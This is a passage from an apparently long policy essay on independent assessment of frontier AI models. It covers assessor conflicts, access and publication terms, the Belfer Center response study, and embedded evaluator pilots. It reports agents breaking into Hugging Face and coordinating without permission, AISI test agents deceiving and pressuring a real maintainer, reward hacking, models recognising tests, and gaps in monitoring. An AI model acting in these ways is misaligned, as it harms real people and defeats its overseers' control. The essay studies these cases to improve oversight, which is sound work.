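The first condition forbids tying payment to the result, but it still lets the developer pay the assessor. An assessor on a fixed fee would earn the same for reporting 57 or 61, but might still expect more future work from the developer after reporting 57. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and tokens to use them. Brundage and colleagues would require money from a source other than the developer at AAL-3. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors paid from a central fund reported far more honestly, although the experiment changed other rules too.

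#### Conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Such conflicts can be large. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to Mowshowitz, but the episode shows how much an assessor might gain from a developer's goodwill.

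Better disclosure and longer waiting periods between jobs would deal with many of these problems, but not with Bak-Coleman's objection that assessors may go easy on a developer to keep access to its next model. To remove that pressure, someone other than the developer would have to choose the assessors.

Some critics suspect a bias in the other direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. An assessor who expects catastrophe might treat 57 as crossing the threshold, while one who hopes for a job at the company might accept the figure too easily. Using several assessors with different backgrounds is better than looking for one with no opinions.

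#### Freedom to publish

An outside assessor's editorial control can be weaker than it appears if the developer controls the evidence. METR wrote the text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, are a more detailed compromise. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If a company refused to let assessors publish the score of 57, under terms like these the assessors could at least tell readers that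 important evidence was missing.

Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information and that safety concerns were not the reason. The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, according to NPR. He said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR.

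Whichever account is right, employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid conversations with staff, but its condition against retaliation protects only the evaluators.

### Access is not evidence

An independent assessor with excellent access may still learn very little, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

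Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer's 100 exercises missed a dangerous ability. Assessors then spend two months at the company and report that they found nothing. If their methods would have revealed such an ability 90% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to about 4%. If their methods would have revealed it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%. Two teams with the same access could publish the same finding even if their methods differed this much.

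Readers need to know what the assessors looked for, how likely they were to find it, and what they could not examine. The likelihood is the hardest to establish. One way to estimate it is to give the assessors a model with a known hidden ability and see whether they discover it.

### Security, secrecy and delay

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to grant deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, such as its size. Leaked details of how the filters work would help attackers, and a malicious assessor could misuse a helpful-only version directly. Assessors who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

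Most of the proposed ways to protect developers' secrets come from other industries. Assessors can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, using temporary accounts that log their activity. The most sensitive documents can stay in a supervised room at the company. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" study a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. They also suggest dividing the work so that no assessor sees everything, and imposing penalties for leaks.

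Assessors also need to keep some test questions private. If the developer saw them, it could train its next model on them, and that model's score would then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, could run the test without revealing the model to the assessor or the questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

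Delay is a harder problem, because a competitor may release its own model within those twenty business days. The developer may also keep changing its model, so that by the time the assessors finish, it no longer plans to release the version they tested. Supervising the assessors also takes skilled employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and having a single employee coordinate the work.

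Developers also want time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a delay. This is reasonable for a flaw in a filter, which attackers could use until the company repairs it, but less reasonable for a finding that the model's true score is 61. The ability needs safeguards whether or not the public knows about it, and a summary without technical details would give attackers little help.

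Some secrets will remain too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators settle disputes over access quickly, and that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under this proposal, a developer that withheld the records behind its score of 57 without a good reason could not count on outsiders to treat the model as below the threshold.

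## What have outside assessments found, and have they changed decisions?

Outside assessors have found serious problems in leading models and have sometimes disagreed with developers about thresholds. There is much less evidence that their findings changed what developers did. Anthropic has revised reports after outside criticism, and it changed its verdict on automated research a few days after METR published an assessment of it. But none of the assessments described below is known to have delayed a release. There is also too little evidence to show whether outside assessment was more useful near a threshold.

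### How often companies respond in public

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. The center's researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and searched them for problems that a company should have dealt with.

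| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, possibly a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Results that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risks with a specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 25 |
| Significant risks without one | 154 |

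A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. By that standard, companies did not respond to 86% of the significant risks. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse results, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include problems that companies fixed without crediting the assessor. The measured response rate would be 14% whether companies fixed 70% of the problems and credited the assessor for only one fix in five, or fixed only 14% and always gave credit. Companies can have good reasons not to announce a fix, since doing so may show attackers where to look for similar flaws. A company might also credit an assessor for a change it had already planned.

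Other benefits of outside assessment never appear as a developer's response to the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives three purposes for outside assessment: validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots and increasing transparency. An assessment that correctly confirms a developer's claim gives the developer nothing to fix. A company may also be more careful because it expects outsiders to check its work, as the plants in Gujarat were under the stricter audit rules.

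The study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted on a finding. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal rules for responding to findings and verifying repairs, like those for food, drugs and finance. One of them, Stephen Casper, is not neutral, because he also worked on the proposals by Charnock, Brundage and their colleagues for deeper access and stronger audits. But readers can accept the study's counts without accepting the recommendations.

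These totals don't separate models near a threshold from the rest. For that, individual assessments are more informative.

### Assessments near a threshold

The table compares five cases involving leading models with one involving weaker models.

| Subject | Assessor and timing | Main result | Agreement with the developer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, before release in November 2025 | Catastrophic risk from self-improvement or uncontrolled copying unlikely | Consistent with OpenAI's decision to release it | OpenAI released the model |
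| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR, in a review published three months after release | Low risk, but inadequate evidence | On the conclusion only | Anthropic planned changes to its report |
| OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research, after the breach | The agents coordinated for days without permission | Not a test of a developer's verdict | No change clearly due to the investigation |
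| Anthropic's pace of research | METR, over 11 weeks, independent of any release | About twice the earlier pace | Partial | Anthropic declared its threshold met |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Agents acted against real people and organizations | Not a test of a developer's verdict | The institute investigated its own test |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | METR, after release | No dangerous abilities beyond those of existing models | DeepSeek took no part | No known change |

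#### A clean result before release

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation and risk assessment of OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by improving AI systems or by "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. METR had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5 in August 2025, but warned that models were increasingly aware of being tested.

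METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came at the time the Frontier Model Forum recommends, and it supported the release. Its value is therefore hard to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would have done after a worse result. The assessment also covered only certain dangers. Less than three months later, OpenAI treated a successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having High cyber capability. This doesn't contradict METR's findings, which concerned different risks, but a clean result for one danger is little evidence about the others.

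#### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research, published in May 2026, is a clearer example of what outsiders can add. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

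METR has good reason to distrust such impressions. In its randomized trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, a result METR called surprising. In 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warned that the true effect could be smaller. The tools had improved between the studies, so the results don't conflict, but self-reports are a weak basis for a threshold decision.

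Anthropic told METR what changes it expected to make to its report. METR took them into account in an updated review but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had responded more quickly to outside comments on its separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6, which it published on February 11. It gave METR a revised version on March 3, nine days before METR's review appeared.

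These changes improved the argument but came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. The May review didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April, so METR was assessing evidence about a model that was no longer the company's most capable.

#### An investigation after a breach

In August 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR reports that several agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board and kept up the intrusion for days. A test of a single agent could easily miss this kind of danger.

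OpenAI began revising its safety framework that month. Press reports linked the revision to the breach itself and to the abilities of its Astra model, so crediting the investigators for it would be wrong.

METR had already started using real incidents as evidence. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), its study of four companies earlier that year drew on public reports, incidents that the companies disclosed privately, and cases of models cheating in METR's own tests. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations. Using real incidents avoids the problem of models recognizing a test, but this evidence is available only after a model has misbehaved, and companies have to notice and report the incidents.

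### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the most direct outside test of a threshold so far. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so METR tried to measure that pace and how much AI contributed to the increase.

METR worked on the project for 11 weeks with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff and finished on October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders had only about a week for some earlier Claude models. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

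Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment of Anthropic used internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The data covered released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR's analysis was independent, but much of its data came from Anthropic.

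#### The estimates

The main measure was Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Estimate | Pace of progress (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
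| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold of 2, but its confidence interval extends much further above 2 than below 1.9. If the values above 1.9 are distributed like the upper half of a bell curve, the chance that the true pace is above 2 is about 40%. This is rough, and METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 may not be the one the policy calls for. Still, in the earlier example with losses of 100 and 10, safeguards were worthwhile once the chance of a crossing passed 9%, so an estimate just below 2 would be a poor reason to wait.

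The lower estimate for all developers is the most awkward result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores may be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation would put Anthropic further below the threshold.

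METR was more confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic's models easily meet the part of the threshold about the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

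#### What inside access added

Outsiders had tried to estimate the speed-up from public information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figures to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa disclosed that some colleagues disagreed and that Claude had checked the math but no other person had.

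Even if Kwa was right, his result is weak evidence about the threshold, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's model, doubling researchers' productivity alone makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Published figures for code output therefore aren't enough to determine whether the pace of progress has doubled.

Data on unreleased models helped METR assess whether the underlying pace had changed. The data make it much less plausible that Mythos was a single jump with no change in that pace, which Mowshowitz points out one could argue from public models alone. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations shaped the result.

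The public can check only part of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Full access to the documents would therefore not have produced a definite answer either.

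#### Did it change Anthropic's decision?

METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk was low. But according to Brinsa, METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as "roughly two" than to put it below 2.

METR published its assessment on November 5. Anthropic still said on November 9 that it had not met the threshold, but reversed its position the next day.

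This is the most likely case of an outside assessment changing a threshold verdict. The timing fits, and the team had finished its work at Anthropic more than a week earlier, so the company probably knew the main findings before they were published. But Anthropic had the data before METR did and could have reached the same conclusion alone. Its lawyers also had reason to avoid understating a risk to investors.

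Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before its verdict changed, so the change came too late to affect the decision to release them.

Of all outside findings, Amazon's report of a jailbreak had the greatest known effect on a release in 2026. Amazon was not an invited assessor, but its report apparently prompted the US export controls on Fable and Mythos in June. The government could compel Anthropic to act, whereas METR could only try to persuade it.

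### Models far from a threshold

In February and March 2025, METR found no evidence that either of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, had dangerous abilities beyond those of existing models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. R1 was not substantially better than V3 at working autonomously. In June, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable at autonomous work as the leading models of late 2024.

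These results had little chance of changing a release, because DeepSeek had already published the models' weights and could not have recalled them even if METR had found something alarming. For this one purpose, the tests were much less useful than an assessment of a leading model before release.

These assessments were still useful for other decisions. The June result suggested that an ability could appear in a freely downloadable model about six months after it appeared in a closed one. A developer or government could use such an estimate to judge how long it has to prepare defenses. METR also checked whether V3's high score on GPQA, a science benchmark, came from seeing the questions in training, and found that it did not.

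Early tests of leading models also produced warnings. In April 2025, METR found no significant evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could act autonomously at a dangerous level. But the model performed impressively on some AI research tasks, and METR recommended monitoring these abilities closely. Ten months later, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the company's research threshold.

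Also in April 2025, METR noticed that OpenAI's o3 was somewhat prone to reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. By June, METR had seen increasingly clear cases, including models that exploited bugs in its scoring code. A model that cheats can look more capable than it is, so this was worth knowing before a threshold decision depended on those scores.

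The comparison partly fits the Forum's claim. Assessments near a threshold concerned decisions developers were still making, while earlier ones provided warnings and better methods. But one organization's reports on a few models can't show which kind was more valuable overall.

### Who gets assessed

Developers mostly invite outsiders to examine their strongest models, a pattern visible in the list of model evaluations that METR published with its recommendations on loss of control. This selection makes it hard to separate the effect of a model being near a threshold from the effect of the developer inviting outsiders.

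| METR's evaluation reports, March 2023 to September 2026 | Number | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| In partnership with the developer | 12 | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Without the developer's involvement | 3 | DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models |

The partnership reports covered stronger models, and METR had the developer's cooperation. The other three reports covered weaker models, which METR examined after release without that cooperation. If METR learned more from the partnerships, the reason could be the models' abilities, the better access or the earlier timing.

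Three reports are also too few to show that assessments of weaker models seldom matter. If one assessment in five found something important, however capable the model, there would still be a 51% chance of three assessments finding nothing important.

Companies that invite outsiders may also be more careful than those that don't. In that case, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it is. The opposite bias is possible too, since a company might invite outsiders mainly when it already suspects a problem.

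Many models receive no public assessment. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. Many of the models were probably far from any threshold, but without published results, outsiders can't tell which ones were close.

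The public may learn little even when developers invite outside testers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the outside testers for one developer's releases. SecureBio tested biological risks, Apollo Research looked for deceptive behavior, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined cyber, biological and chemical abilities. The evaluators could publish their work after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it, and the company also published its own summary of their main findings. This comparison can include only assessments that were made public.

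A fair comparison would choose models at different distances from a threshold, partly at random, and give the same assessors equal time and access for each. The assessors would record the developer's planned decision beforehand and then check whether their findings changed it. Until someone does this, the argument for concentrating outside scrutiny near a threshold rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and uncertainty.

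### When a test causes harm

Testing a capable model can itself be dangerous. On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* states that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by the models, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it, according to Dunton (2026) in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI knew of no real-world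 harm but treated the case as a serious security incident.

The test conditions contributed to what happened. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what the models could do in the hands of an attacker. Cyber Daily adds that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The testers had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

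AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, suggests that the faulty setup does not fully explain what happened. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they have become safer or only better at recognizing the test.

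The clearest change at AISI is that it no longer assumes alignment training will keep a model within unstated limits. It also disclosed the incident within about nine days and published a technical report so other testers could learn from it. Anyone running similar tests would be wise to state which actions are forbidden, check that every task has a legitimate solution, and block access to systems outside the test.

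Tighter limits can make a test less informative. A model without internet access can't look up a recent software flaw, as a real attacker's model could, so its score may understate the danger. A copy of selected websites inside a closed network would preserve some of the realism, although the model might detect that the setup is artificial.

Outside assessment carries these risks, but excluding outsiders would not remove them, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests. In the earlier example, if each outside test had a 2% chance of causing harm of 100 units, the expected harm would be 2 units, enough to narrow the range in which the test is worthwhile. More capable models can do more damage when a test goes wrong, so the expected harm is likely to be highest near a threshold, where the Forum expects the benefits to be greatest.

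## Should scrutiny wait for a threshold or a release?

Outside scrutiny shouldn't wait for a release, because developers often use a model in their own work long before the public can. A threshold is a better trigger, since a developer can test an internal model against it. But a threshold covers only what a model can do, and the risk from internal use also depends on what staff let the model do and how closely they watch it. The most promising proposal is to keep a small outside team at the company permanently and add people when a model approaches a threshold.

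### When could outsiders look?

The table compares seven possible times for an outside assessment. It draws mainly on Charnock and colleagues' paper about embedded assessment, published with GovAI in September 2026.

| Time | What it catches best | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Bad behavior that training rewards, even if the finished model hides it | Outsiders see commercially sensitive methods, and the model's abilities may still grow |
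| Before internal deployment | Dangers to the company's own systems | The company's research has to wait, and staff may give the model new tools the next day |
| Before public release | Misuse by the public and flaws in filters | The launch may slip, and internal use has already begun |
| At fixed intervals | Gradual changes, and weaknesses the company promised to fix | Each round takes staff time, and the company can prepare for it |
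| After an incident | Failures that nobody had thought to test for | The harm has already happened |
| Unannounced | Problems that a company would tidy up before a planned visit | The company must arrange vetting and supervision at short notice, and may have to pause a training run |
| Continuously | Changes as they happen, and fixes that stop working | Both sides need permanent staff, and assessors may grow too close to the company |

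Tests during training can reveal things that tests of the finished model would miss. For example, a model's tendency to scheme may grow during training and then become hidden because the model has learned to make its stated reasoning look innocent. Charnock and colleagues point out that such tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

More frequent reviews are also more likely to catch a problem before it causes an incident. Suppose a gap in a company's monitoring lasts 50 days before it leads to an incident. An annual review would fall within those 50 days about 14% of the time, and a quarterly review about 55% of the time, though the reviewers would still have to notice the gap.

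Surprise visits help against a company that would hide a problem before a planned visit, and inspectors already use them for nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. They would be no better than planned visits at catching an honest mistake if both happened equally often on average. They also add less when the evidence, such as months of logs, is hard to fake.

### Why a test before release comes too late

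In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued against treating unreleased models as safe, because employees could misuse a model, thieves could steal its weights, or the model could act against its developer. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might run without permission inside the company or try to corrupt its successor. It also argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. The incident occurred while OpenAI was testing its own models, so even a review just before internal deployment might have come too late.

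METR's early 2026 study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI suggests that such risks are more than theoretical. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals, such as getting more computing power. Starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it going once the company is looking for it.

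According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored eight points above Claude Mythos Preview and more than twelve above Claude Mythos 5 on the company's test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a rule based on releases would never have required a test of it.

This is only one benchmark, and nobody has published a way to convert eight points into months of progress. The newer Mythos model also scored lower than the older one, so the scores don't track general ability closely. But they do show that a company's strongest released model can be a poor guide to what it is using internally.

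Longer tests before release can even widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public unless the company also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. A company that keeps working during such a delay gets four months further ahead of the public. If progress is about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those four months bring as much progress as eight months did at the earlier pace.

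A delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to repair filters that will protect the public. But it does little about the risks from internal deployment, which continue during the delay.

A threshold trigger could address part of this problem, because it can apply to a model that the company never releases. But suppose a company gives one of its existing models permission to start training runs and change the code that monitors them. The model can now do far more damage, but this change wouldn't trigger scrutiny under any capability threshold, because the model's scores on capability tests stay the same.

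### The case for working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Their access is comparable to that of employees who assess the same risks.

Charnock and colleagues argue that some weaknesses are visible only in the systems a company actually uses. The company could build a copy for remote testers, but the real systems change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched. Employees also know things that nobody has written down. On-site evaluators can compare the company's documents with employees' accounts and the systems' behavior.

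The paper recommends starting with three areas:

- Monitoring: whether the company would notice harmful behavior by its AI agents, and whether a reviewer would learn of it in time.
- Security controls and permissions: whether other restrictions would contain an agent if monitoring failed.
- Alignment: whether models keep to their intended goals during training and use, and whether current methods will work on more capable models.

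Charnock and colleagues want this work to be continuous because a company's models, tools and monitoring change quickly. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, covering their evidence, what they could not establish and which of their recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would publish its response. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body and, if that failed, eventually to a government.

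Other industries have permanent inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and the main federal bank regulator keeps staff at the largest banks. These examples suggest that outsiders can work in sensitive places, but those inspectors represent the government and a plant or bank can't send them away, whereas AI evaluators work at the company's invitation.

Voluntary access can also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because they may face bad publicity or lawsuits over what evaluators find, while rivals that keep evaluators out avoid both. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage well-intentioned companies. Agreed rules on publication and legal protection would help, but only requiring every leading developer to grant access would remove the disadvantage.

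### What the first two pilots found

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some agent activity was not monitored, and the monitors sometimes missed harmful behavior in the activity they covered. METR thought at least one flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

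Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR did not think any of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. But the pilot covered only part of the monitoring system, and METR's public account doesn't mention a test of whether alerts reach reviewers in time. The account also doesn't describe a formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem.

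The second pilot took place in July and August. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They worked through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries.

The investigators couldn't question the model or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they estimated that the transcripts lacked about 10% of the agents' activity. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even so, they could describe how the agents under investigation had coordinated and what had motivated them. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of the main motives was an interest in how the test was scored.

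Both pilots were very small. The first took one person about 15 working days. The second took 18 days of staff time on site, assuming all three investigators were present every day. Its AI-assisted analysis also used about $400,000 in computing credits, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire basic audit.

The Anthropic pilot is better evidence for embedded assessment, because it found weaknesses before they were known to have caused harm. The OpenAI pilot supports a narrower argument that evaluators already working there could have started sooner, because they would have known the systems and had their access agreed. They might also have noticed beforehand that OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover the tests involved.

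### What chief executives promised, and what followed

In September 2026, as public concern grew after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, a much weaker commitment.

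Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than either Amodei's promise or Altman's.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have received company equipment and workspace. According to Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

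OpenAI announced its first projects in November, and each has a limited scope:

- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.)
- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its work will cover training, testing and internal deployment.
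- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The limit on publication removes much of what the public could gain from embedded assessment.

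Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

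*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will better show whether the first projects were a step toward Altman's promise or a substitute for it.

### Why keep thresholds as a trigger?

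None of these proposals makes thresholds the only reason to call in outsiders, but there are good arguments for keeping them as one.

The first argument for a threshold is that qualified assessors are scarce. An outside capability test is most useful when the chance of a crossing is low but no longer negligible, so a threshold helps assessors decide where to spend their time. Money may be less of an obstacle than people, at least for METR, the best-known organization, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

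A permanent presence would also take developers' time, but that burden seems smaller when compared with the disruption from an incident. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face breach had temporarily slowed its model development and caused expensive research delays.

Security is another reason for restraint, because evaluators are targets for attackers. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. However, Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than working remotely, since evaluators can use the company's own devices and needn't send credentials over the internet. Security is therefore a better argument for controlling access carefully than for postponing it until a threshold is near.

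The strongest argument for using a threshold is that a company can write it down before it knows how its next model will perform. This makes it harder for the company to invite outside assessors when it expects good results and put them off when it doesn't, as it may do if it decides case by case.

This advantage depends on people being able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic and METR did not fully agree about the July 2026 models. Outsiders also rely on the company to tell them that a trigger has occurred, since many triggers are visible only inside the company.

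### A small team that grows

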